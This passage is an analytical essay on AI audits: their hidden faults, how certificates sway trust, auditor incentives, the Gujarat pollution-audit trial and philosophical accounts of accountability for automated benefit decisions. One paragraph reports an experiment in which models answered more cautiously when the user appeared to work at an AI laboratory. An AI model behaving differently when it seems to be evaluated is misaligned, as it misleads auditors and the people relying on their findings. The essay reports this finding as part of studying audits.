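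This is a single case study of the researchers' own code, and other teams may make fewer or different mistakes. Li and colleagues report that none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of their proposed checks, but none could have passed, because they had not fully implemented two of the checks. The study shows that such faults happen and can go unnoticed, but not how common they are. It proposes that auditors publish a record of every fault they found and repaired, which would take little effort and let readers see whether anyone looked for faults.

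### Passing the wrong test

Some audits measure accurately but omit the most important question. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used patients' predicted costs as a substitute for their need for care. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs might have passed it.

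Yet outside researchers discovered this problem in 2019 through a kind of audit, in which they compared the scores with the patients' actual health. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want to keep audits, but they want auditors to ask who chose the system's goal, which alternatives that person considered, and whether the people affected can contest a decision.

An auditor's presence may change how the most advanced models behave. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, though the differences were small on average. A model that is more careful with auditors than with customers will look safer in an audit than it is.

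These cases are strong evidence that passing an audit does not always mean the risk is low. They are weaker evidence that audits usually fail in this way, because researchers tend to study audits they already suspect.

### How people read certificates

A flawed certificate misleads only people who notice it and believe it. Experiments with members of the public suggest that many do neither.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second group was told that a reliable agency had certified the AI's processes as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed the AI would take their preferences into account. A fourth group got a certified human adviser. The type of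 assurance made almost no difference to how much people trusted the adviser or how much they invested. Learning afterwards whether the investment had succeeded affected their trust far more.

If real investors behave the same way, the argument fails at its second step, because people who ignore a certificate cannot be misled by it. They would also ignore a certificate that a safe system had earned. However, the experiment used imaginary money, and people may look more carefully for a certificate when they can lose their savings.

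Tausch and colleagues review earlier research, which has mixed results. One study of AI certification labels found no effect on trust, while a study of security seals on shopping websites found that the seals increased trust and eased customers' concerns. In surveys, about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. These answers may not match how people act when they see a certificate.

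The wording of a label can also affect some attitudes but not others. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge AI systems in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and made people more likely to credit it with the human quality of goodwill. The participants read general guidelines rather than a certificate for a specific car, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about audits.

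One study suggests that a label may change what people think of an AI system without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their trust in its moral judgement by at most 0.18 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who did not about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The warnings did little to make people less susceptible to the chatbot's advice. If labels generally work this way, safety warnings would be less useful, but a misleading certificate would also do less damage.

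Judges, purchasing managers and regulators are probably more important readers of audits than consumers, because they can decide whether thousands of people will be subject to a system. The evidence about these readers is mostly individual examples. Jin and colleagues cite the federal case *U.S. v. Anderson*, in which the court held that a DNA program's compliance with the relevant standards, including that of the body behind ASB 018, weighed in favour of admitting its results. Compliance was only one of several factors, so the court might have admitted the results without it.

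In New York, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software was free of bias, although the law requires only that they publish audit figures. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who claimed that a bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another problem they describe involves an auditor that declared tools had "passed" although the firm lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by this firm that reported a failure.

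These examples show that sellers use audits to claim more than the audits support, but not that experienced buyers believe the claims. A good test would offer purchasing managers the same AI system with and without a certificate, and record what they bought and how closely they planned to supervise it. None of the experiments described here did this, so there is little evidence about experienced buyers, the readers who matter most.

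### Less care and more use

Risk compensation is economists' term for people taking more risks when they feel safer. Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. In his analysis, fewer people inside cars died but more pedestrians did, and the regulations had not reduced total deaths.

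Later research did not find that seat belts make drivers reckless. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American states that made seat belts compulsory at different times. More people wore belts and fewer people in cars died. More reckless driving should have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets similarly found that most did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks.

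A safety cap on a medicine bottle is a closer parallel to a certificate, because it can make parents less watchful. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), W. Kip Viscusi found that child-resistant caps had not clearly reduced aspirin poisonings in the United States, and that poisonings from similar medicines without such caps had increased. He concluded that the caps had made parents less careful with medicines in general. But Gregory Rodgers (1996) estimated that after the caps became compulsory for prescription drugs, young children's deaths from those drugs were about 45 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Some parents may have become less careful, but on his figures the caps still saved many lives.

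On this evidence, risk compensation occurs in some settings but is usually too weak to cancel the benefit of a device that works, such as a seat belt, which protects even reckless drivers. This is only partly reassuring about audits, because a certificate that misses the main danger provides no protection to offset a loss of caution. If a hospital buys a badly tested diagnostic system, even a small drop in how carefully staff double-check its results makes patients worse off.

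How much extra use would cancel an audit's benefit is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an audit leads a company to fix faults in its AI system, so that harm per decision falls by 20 per cent. Reassured customers then use the system 30 per cent more. Total harm is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times its old level, a rise of 4 per cent. In general, if harm per decision falls by a share *r* and use rises by a share *g*,

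new total harm ÷ old total harm = (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)

and total harm stays the same when *g* = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). For a 20 per cent reduction, the break-even is a 25 per cent rise in use.

| Fall in harm per decision | Rise in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The less harm an audit prevents, the smaller the increase in use needed to cancel its benefit. An audit that halves the harm from each use of a system still reduces total harm unless use at least doubles. An audit that cuts the harm from each use by only 5 per cent increases total harm if customers, reassured by the audit, use the system 6 per cent more.

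If the customers' staff also check the system's output less closely, a smaller rise in use is enough to cancel the benefit. For example, if less careful checking raises harm per decision by 10 per cent, harm per decision becomes 0.8 × 1.1, or 88 per cent of the old level, and a 14 per cent rise in use cancels the benefit. The effect would be smaller where staff already approve requests without reading them (approval fatigue), because their checking could not get much worse.

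The audit is also responsible only for the growth in AI use that it causes, which counts in its favour because use is growing anyway. If use would have risen by 10 per cent without the audit, total harm would have reached 1.10 times its old level. With the audit, it reaches 1.04 times that level, about 5 per cent lower than it would have been otherwise.

The extra decisions may also replace decisions that people used to make. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejected 100 of 1,000 applicants a year, and its staff wrongly rejected 36 of another 300. After the audit, the software handles all 1,300 at an error rate of 8 per cent and wrongly rejects 104. The software's errors have risen by 4 per cent, but the employer's total has fallen from 136 to 104. The total would have risen only if the staff had wrongly rejected fewer than 4 of their 300 applicants.

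Audit requirements can also discourage employers from using AI tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. This is the opposite of what the false-assurance argument predicts, though the report does not establish how many employers did this. Avoiding the tools reduced harm if they discriminated more than the recruiters who replaced them, but otherwise it may have increased harm.

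Nobody appears to have measured all four steps for a single AI audit. The argument is most plausible when an audit misses the main danger, its audience trusts it, and it opens a large new market. An example would be a certificate that lets hospitals buy a type of system they would not otherwise have considered. The argument is least plausible for New York's bias audits, which few employers publish and some avoid by giving up the tools.

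### Licensed private auditors

A proposal to give private auditors a larger role has made this an urgent political question. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, wants the government to set outcome-based safety standards and license private "independent verification organizations" to check AI developers against them. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about AI safety from politics.

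Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023. In *Regulatory Markets* they argue that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI directly and cannot keep up with it. The government would instead license private regulators, and competition for clients would give them a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose results fell short, which should be easier than supervising every developer itself.

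The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks competition would have the opposite effect. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the licensed auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If the agency's staff thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification too, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once.

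Letting developers choose their auditors can create false assurance even if no auditor lowers its standards. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. A developer assigned one auditor would get its unsafe system passed 10 per cent of the time, while a developer that could try all five until one passed it would succeed 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Competition for clients would also give auditors a reason to be more lenient, which would raise the 10 per cent error rate.

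The credit ratings may be the closest to a complete example of the false-assurance argument. The ratings did not match the real risk, many investors relied on them and bought more of the bundles, and the losses spread far beyond the banks and the agencies. But house prices and heavy borrowing also contributed to the crisis, and Scholl himself writes that some banks knew what they were doing. The AAA rating was valuable to those banks because others accepted it, whether or not they believed it themselves.

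Supporters of private auditors can reply that a bad auditor would lose its government licence, and that damage to its reputation would drive away customers. Arthur Andersen's customers left after the accounting firm failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Scholl answers that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few remain, and that the accountants of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to pay only $745,000. Revocation also depends on the government noticing that an auditor's clients cause more harm than other auditors' clients. For rare and serious failures this could take many years, because dozens of failures must occur before the government can establish that one group is safer than another.

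*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) defends independent certification but accepts that industry can capture the certifiers. It therefore calls for governance in the public interest, independent oversight, openness about methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results. These checks would expose a certifier that passed systems its competitors failed, but they would not help if all the certifiers became lenient together, as the rating agencies did.

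Another hope in the paper is that buyers will reward certified systems, so that companies compete to be trustworthy. That would make certification worth paying for, but it would also increase the use of certified systems, as intended. The break-even calculation therefore applies fully if the certificates do little to reduce harm.

Another remedy, which regulators considered for the rating agencies, is to assign auditors to clients at random so that developers can't shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive auditors to improve their methods. He thinks supporters must choose between having auditors compete for clients and letting them be strict without losing business.

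### Who controls the findings

An auditor's independence also depends on what the auditor may publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow development and admit outside evaluators to verify that they were doing so. According to Krywko, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

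Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The law professor Lilian Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Their suspicion is reasonable, because almost any detailed finding about an AI model includes proprietary information, and an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction is honest or just convenient for the company. But some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working method for misusing a model would increase the danger.

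An opinion piece in the Financial Express, by an adviser to large companies who also invests in start-ups, suggests a way to separate the two. The evaluators would control their technical conclusions. The company could correct errors and identify information that would be dangerous to release, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would include the evaluators' conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement. The company could not suppress a finding by disputing its wording, and the public would know when something had been withheld. Readers could not be sure of that with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from it.

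Close access to a company can compromise auditors' independence. Chiodo says auditors mainly need to talk to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Edwards says this arrangement is likely to lead to "cultural capture". Companies could reduce this risk by rotating the auditors regularly, but the new auditors would have to learn the systems each time.

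On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord makes outside audits an expected part of running a leading AI company. However, it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that restricted its auditor or ignored the findings would risk its reputation and the government's goodwill but would face no penalty under the accord.

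### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence that better rules can fix audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as the banks had chosen and paid the rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of an alternative with 473 factories.

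Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. So out of every 100 factories, auditors passed 93. Even if all 7 that they failed were violators, 52 of the 93 that passed (56 per cent) were violators too. Passing an audit therefore lowered the probability that a factory was breaking the limit only from 59 per cent to 56 per cent at best.

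The researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' incentives for about half the factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from finding more honest people. The new rules also reduced the risk to people living near the factories, because the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

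The Gujarat trial also partly answers Scholl. Its auditors stopped competing for clients but still had a financial reason to do good work, because their pay depended on accuracy. But the trial changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed, or whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. It also did not test whether auditors would invent better methods, which is what Hadfield and Clark expect from competition.

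The regulator's powers also mattered. It could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report threatened a heavy polluter. An AI developer has less to fear from an honest report under the White House accord, which is voluntary.

More scrutiny alone may achieve much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports another trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections of some factories. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspections were no more likely to identify the most extreme polluters or to lead to costly penalties.

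The repeat measurements would be fairly easy to adopt for hiring software. A second team could recalculate the impact ratios from the original data for a random sample of employers, and the city could stop using auditors whose figures were often wrong. The Comptroller's review of 32 published audits showed how much even a second reading can find. For benchmark results, a second team with its own software would probably have noticed that a fairness score of 0.99 meant the opposite of what it seemed to mean.

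A second team could repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but neither team could measure the chance of a catastrophe as an instrument measures dust. There are also few qualified auditors to choose from at random. The auditors in Gujarat only had to report a known quantity honestly. An equally honest auditor who followed the genotyping standard could still test the DNA software with the true number of contributors and accurately report a result that no analyst would get in a real case.

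## What accountability is worth where it prevents nothing

The new audit rules in Gujarat are easy to defend because factories polluted less under them. The value of accountability is harder to judge when just as many people are harmed with it as without it. Philosophers disagree about its value in such cases, and part of their disagreement is about what it means to hold someone responsible.

### Two benefits offices

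Suppose two public offices use AI systems to decide claims for disability benefit. Each decides 10,000 claims a year and refuses 100 people who qualify. At the closed office, a refused claimant gets a one-line letter and can do nothing about it. At the open office, she can learn why the system refused her, contest the decision before an official who can reverse it, and get compensation for the months she went without the benefit.

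Most people would probably rather deal with the open office, but the obvious reason is that it does less harm. Although both offices make 100 errors, the open office repairs some of them, and a claimant who is paid three months late is better off than one who is never paid.

To find out whether accountability has any worth beyond this, we have to remove the difference in harm. Suppose a computer later finds the closed office's errors and pays each claimant what she would have received at the open office, just as late. Suppose also that neither office learns from its errors. The only remaining difference is that somebody at the open office had to give the claimant reasons and listen to her reply.

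### Counting only effects

On one view, that difference matters only if it has further effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a utilitarian approach that justifies praise and blame by their social benefits. Kun applies similar reasoning to AI, treating sanctions as tools for steering future behaviour. Someone who holds this view can count a claimant's relief at understanding the refusal, or her greater trust in the office next time, as benefits, but would consider the hearings a waste of money if they produced none.

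The view is attractive because hearings compete with other uses of the same budget. If hearings cost $400,000 a year and the benefit is $10,000 per person per year, the money could support 40 more disabled people. A defender of hearings has to explain to those 40 people why giving others reasons for decisions is more important than giving them an income.

Even for someone who judges accountability only by its effects, however, future behaviour is not the only effect that counts. Kun gives the example of the Magna Carta of 1215, which let four of 25 elected barons demand "immediate redress" when the king broke its terms. Redress may teach a king to behave better, but it also gives something back to the person he wronged. Back payment likewise benefits a claimant even if the office repeats the same error the next day.

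### Owing someone an answer

The opposing view is that people who wrong someone owe that person an answer, whatever the answer achieves. Its best-known source is *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture on free will. Some philosophers had defended blame and punishment on the grounds that they regulate behaviour. Strawson has a critic reply that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for such practices, and he largely agrees with the critic.

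Strawson's reason is that people care a lot about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment expresses a demand for basic goodwill. Strawson contrasts it with the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We can talk and even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we cannot reason with him.

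Strawson was writing about relations between people, so applying his ideas to an office extends them. An AI system has no contempt for anyone, but the officials who decided not to give refused claimants reasons may have shown indifference to them. In the revised example, the closed office pays its claimants properly but treats them only as cases to manage, while the open office treats them as people who might have a good argument.

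Gary Watson's 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility" distinguishes attributability from accountability, as Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and what she values. She is accountable for it if it is fair to impose sanctions on her for it. This distinction helps to identify what a claimant could hold against the officials. A single wrong refusal by the software may express nobody's values, but the policy of giving no reasons expresses the values of whoever chose it. Whether it would be fair to punish that person is a separate question, since she may have had no money for hearings.

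Watson's "accountability" also differs from Bovens's, which requires a forum that can question the actor. The head of the closed office may deserve a sanction, and so be accountable in Watson's sense, even though no forum can question her. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that a person or group is responsible "to others for something". If the office owes the claimant an answer, it cannot meet that obligation by sending parliament an annual report on its error rate.

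An answer need not involve punishment. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a book chapter that builds on Watson, separates answerability from liability and argues that anyone who holds another person answerable must be ready to listen to the answer. The claimant may learn that her doctor sent the wrong form and that the office's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had. The office would then have given her the answer it owed her, even though nobody there deserved blame.

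Strawson only partly supports this view, though. He agrees that blame and punishment regulate behaviour, and says we may have good reason to drop or change a practice that does not work. McGeer (2014) even reads him as a consequentialist, someone who judges practices by their results. Strawson also describes how people react to being wronged, but this does not prove that a public office must pay for a hearing each time. His argument does make it hard to believe that a claimant who asks for reasons wants only money or better service in future.

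### Two meanings of "defensible"

An office that has to answer for a decision will try to show that the decision was defensible. "Defensible" can mean that the decision was justified by what the office could have known at the time, or that the office would be hard to penalize for it. Sellers of governance tools can promise both at once, but only a justified decision has moral worth of its own.

Whether a decision was justified does not depend on how it turned out. Suppose a careful office tests its AI system on 5,000 old claims, has doctors check the results and finds very few errors. A month later, hospitals unexpectedly change how they code a common illness, and the system wrongly refuses 100 people. A reckless office buys a similar system without testing it, and by chance nothing goes wrong.

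In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) examines why people judge such cases by their results anyway. He imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will regret only a little carelessness. He is equally negligent in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road. Nagel calls it moral luck when we still judge people for something that depends on factors beyond their control.

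Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence we seem to judge people by their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. If so, the careful office has nothing to reproach itself for, however much harm occurred, because it had no fault. The reckless office had a good deal of fault but escapes judgement because no harm occurred.

Outcomes can be a very misleading guide to how careful an office was. Suppose 90 careful offices each have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster, and 10 reckless ones each have a 20 per cent chance. On average, 1.8 careful offices and 2 reckless ones will have a disaster. Nearly half the offices that have disasters will have done nothing wrong, while eight of the ten reckless ones will avoid disaster and attract no attention. A record of what each office knew and tested would help to distinguish the careful offices from the reckless ones, which is a reason to want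 such records even when they prevent nothing.

Nagel accepts that we can judge a decision by what could be known at the time, but adds that "this is not the end of the story". He thinks that when people take large risks with others' lives, the result partly determines what they have done. He also finds it irrational to blame people for luck, and he offers no solution to the conflict. The careful office can reasonably say that its decision was justified, but it would be odd for it to conclude that the 100 people are not its concern.

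Being hard to sanction is different, because it can change while the decision stays the same. The reckless office becomes harder to sanction when a deadline for lawsuits passes, its log disappears or it hires a better lawyer, but none of this makes its decision to skip the tests any better. Power's plea for tolerance of reasonable mistakes is a good argument for protecting the careful office's staff from sanctions, since they might otherwise refuse to make difficult decisions. But that protection is worth having because the staff acted reasonably or because it leads to better decisions, so it has no moral value when it protects the reckless office.

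The same goes for the evidence that governance tools produce. An accurate test report helps the careful office show that it was justified, while a certificate that the reckless office obtained without testing only makes that office harder to sanction.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes, when harm occurs, it seems that nobody did anything wrong and nobody could have prevented it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines make this much more common. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it behaves, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If a candle burns your house down while you are using it normally, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

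Matthias thinks people can be responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide, and having alternatives. One of his examples is a system that detects lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this makes false alarms more common. If it tells a healthy person that he has cancer, Matthias says we cannot justly blame the programmers, who chose the less dangerous kind of error. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

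Later writers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think nothing can close it, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. Other proposals fall between these views. Goetze, for example, proposes that people bear vicarious responsibility for a system because they are morally entangled with it. The careful office is in a similar position, since it has a special duty to the 100 people even though it was not at fault.

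Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four gaps. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, lists them as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, the gaps concern who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to the person it affected, how a public body answers to citizens, and who should work to prevent the next failure. *AUDITA* claims that its audit records help with culpability and public accountability by supplying evidence that both require. Limiting the claim to these two is sensible, because a record cannot give anyone the time or the duty to explain a refusal to a claimant.

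The legal gap is also narrower than the moral one. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but strict liability would make the office pay for every wrong refusal, even when it was not at fault. He notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Nagel thinks strict liability may have its uses in law but seems irrational as a moral position. A claimant can therefore be entitled to compensation even if she can't fairly blame anyone.

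### Whether a named approver closes the gap

Many organisations try to close the accountability gap by having a named employee approve each decision and logging the approvals. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that without traceable records nobody can establish who contributed to a harm, which is a good reason to keep the log. But being named in the log does not mean that the employee was in control.

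Matthias considered having a human expert verify the cancer diagnoses and accept responsibility for them. He rejected the idea because the machine was built for places without such experts, and if every machine had an expert available, nobody would need the machines. A benefits office does have qualified staff, but it usually buys an AI system to save their time. If one employee must approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. She may see only the system's summary, and her manager may expect her to finish the list.

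The employee does not know the relevant facts and has few real alternatives, so she does not meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility. Two of the ordinary excuses Strawson lists, "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative", fit her well. Her name in the log makes her easy to blame without giving her control, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The responsibility gap remains, and the office has now wronged the employee as well as the claimant.

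A theorem about group decisions suggests that bad management is only part of the difficulty. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups whose members judge options, such as job candidates, by several criteria. If the procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility (roughly, by making different people responsible for different parts of the outcome), one person must determine the decision alone. The theorem concerns votes, so it applies to AI only by analogy. But it suggests that one approver can carry the whole responsibility only if she really determines the decision, and in the example the software, its maker and her manager have already determined most of it.

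Looking for someone who controlled the policy is more promising. Nobody at the office could predict that the system would refuse a particular woman in March, but the head of the office could know that it would make about 100 such errors a year. She also decided how much time staff would have and whether claimants could contest the result. Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. The head of the office can answer for accepting the error rate and for what happens to the people it affects, even if she can't explain every refusal.

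This works only when such a person exists and others can hold her accountable. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents with no identifiable owner, where it may be futile to search for a responsible person or company. Neither problem excuses a public benefits office, which has a head, a budget and a minister above it.

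### How many extra errors

So far both offices have made the same number of errors. But giving reasons may require a simpler system that makes more errors, and the two views would then lead to different choices.

Take the original closed office, which wrongly refuses 100 people and repairs nothing. At the open office, suppose 30 per cent of the wrongly refused contest the decision, 80 per cent of those win, and winning repairs 90 per cent of the harm, because the money comes late. On average, each error then does 1 − (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 78.4 per cent, of the harm it would have done at the closed office. In general, the open office does no more harm in total as long as its errors do not exceed

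*N* ÷ (1 − *c* × *s* × *r*)

where *N* is the number of errors at the closed office, *c* is the share of wrongly refused people who contest, *s* is the share of contests they win, and *r* is the share of the harm that winning repairs. Here the limit is 127, so someone who counts only effects would accept up to 27 extra errors, or fewer once the cost of the hearings is included. If only 10 per cent contested, the limit would be 7 extra errors, and if 90 per cent did, it would be 184. If the harm were irreversible, as when a system misses a cancer until it is too late to treat, *r* would be zero and the limit would be none.

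This answer is clear, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose the closed office starts using a chatbot that gives refused claimants a convincing false reason and a hearing that cannot change anything. If nobody ever finds out, the claimants may feel as satisfied as they would at the open office, at a lower cost. Someone who counts only people's feelings would then have to prefer the chatbot. If she instead counts what people want, she can object that they want true reasons, but she then accepts that a real answer matters to people apart from any comfort it brings. Punishing the employee who has 72 seconds per case raises the same problem, because the punishment might reassure the public even though the employee does not deserve it.

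Someone who thinks the office owes claimants an answer would accept more than 27 extra errors, but has trouble saying how many more. Suppose she counts leaving a wronged person without an answer as an additional harm, 10 per cent as bad as the refusal. The closed office's total harm rises from 100 to 110, and the limit for the open office rises to 140 errors. About 34 of those 140 people would win their cases and 106 would never get their benefit, compared with 100 at the closed office. Six more people would go without an income so that everybody could have an answer, and they could reasonably complain.

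She might call the answer a right and refuse to weigh it against accuracy. The office would then have to choose the most accurate system that lets people contest decisions, even if a system without that option would make far fewer errors. That is plausible when the difference in errors is small and a public body has power over people who cannot go elsewhere. It is much less plausible for the cancer system in a rural clinic, where the extra errors could cause deaths and most patients would probably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a better explanation.

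The most defensible position seems to be that a real answer has some worth of its own, but not enough to justify much additional serious harm. Letting claimants argue their case may justify a few more delayed payments, but a real answer would not justify a few more missed cancers. A wide range of cases falls between these examples, and neither view offers a way of weighing answers against harm that the other would have to accept.

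A low error rate also does not settle who is responsible for a particular error or explain why it happened. Matthias argues that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not settle who is responsible when one fails. A refused claimant who learns that the system is right 99 per cent of the time still does not know why it was wrong about her.

The comparison also assumes that the closed office's error count is correct. Claimants often know facts that are missing from their files, and an office that never hears from them may count a wrong refusal as a correct one. If the closed office actually made 150 errors instead of 100, the open office could make 191 before doing more harm than the closed one, even on the view that counts only effects. Anyone who asks claimants to give up their right to contest decisions in exchange for greater accuracy should therefore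 first have that accuracy checked by someone who has spoken to the people the system refused.
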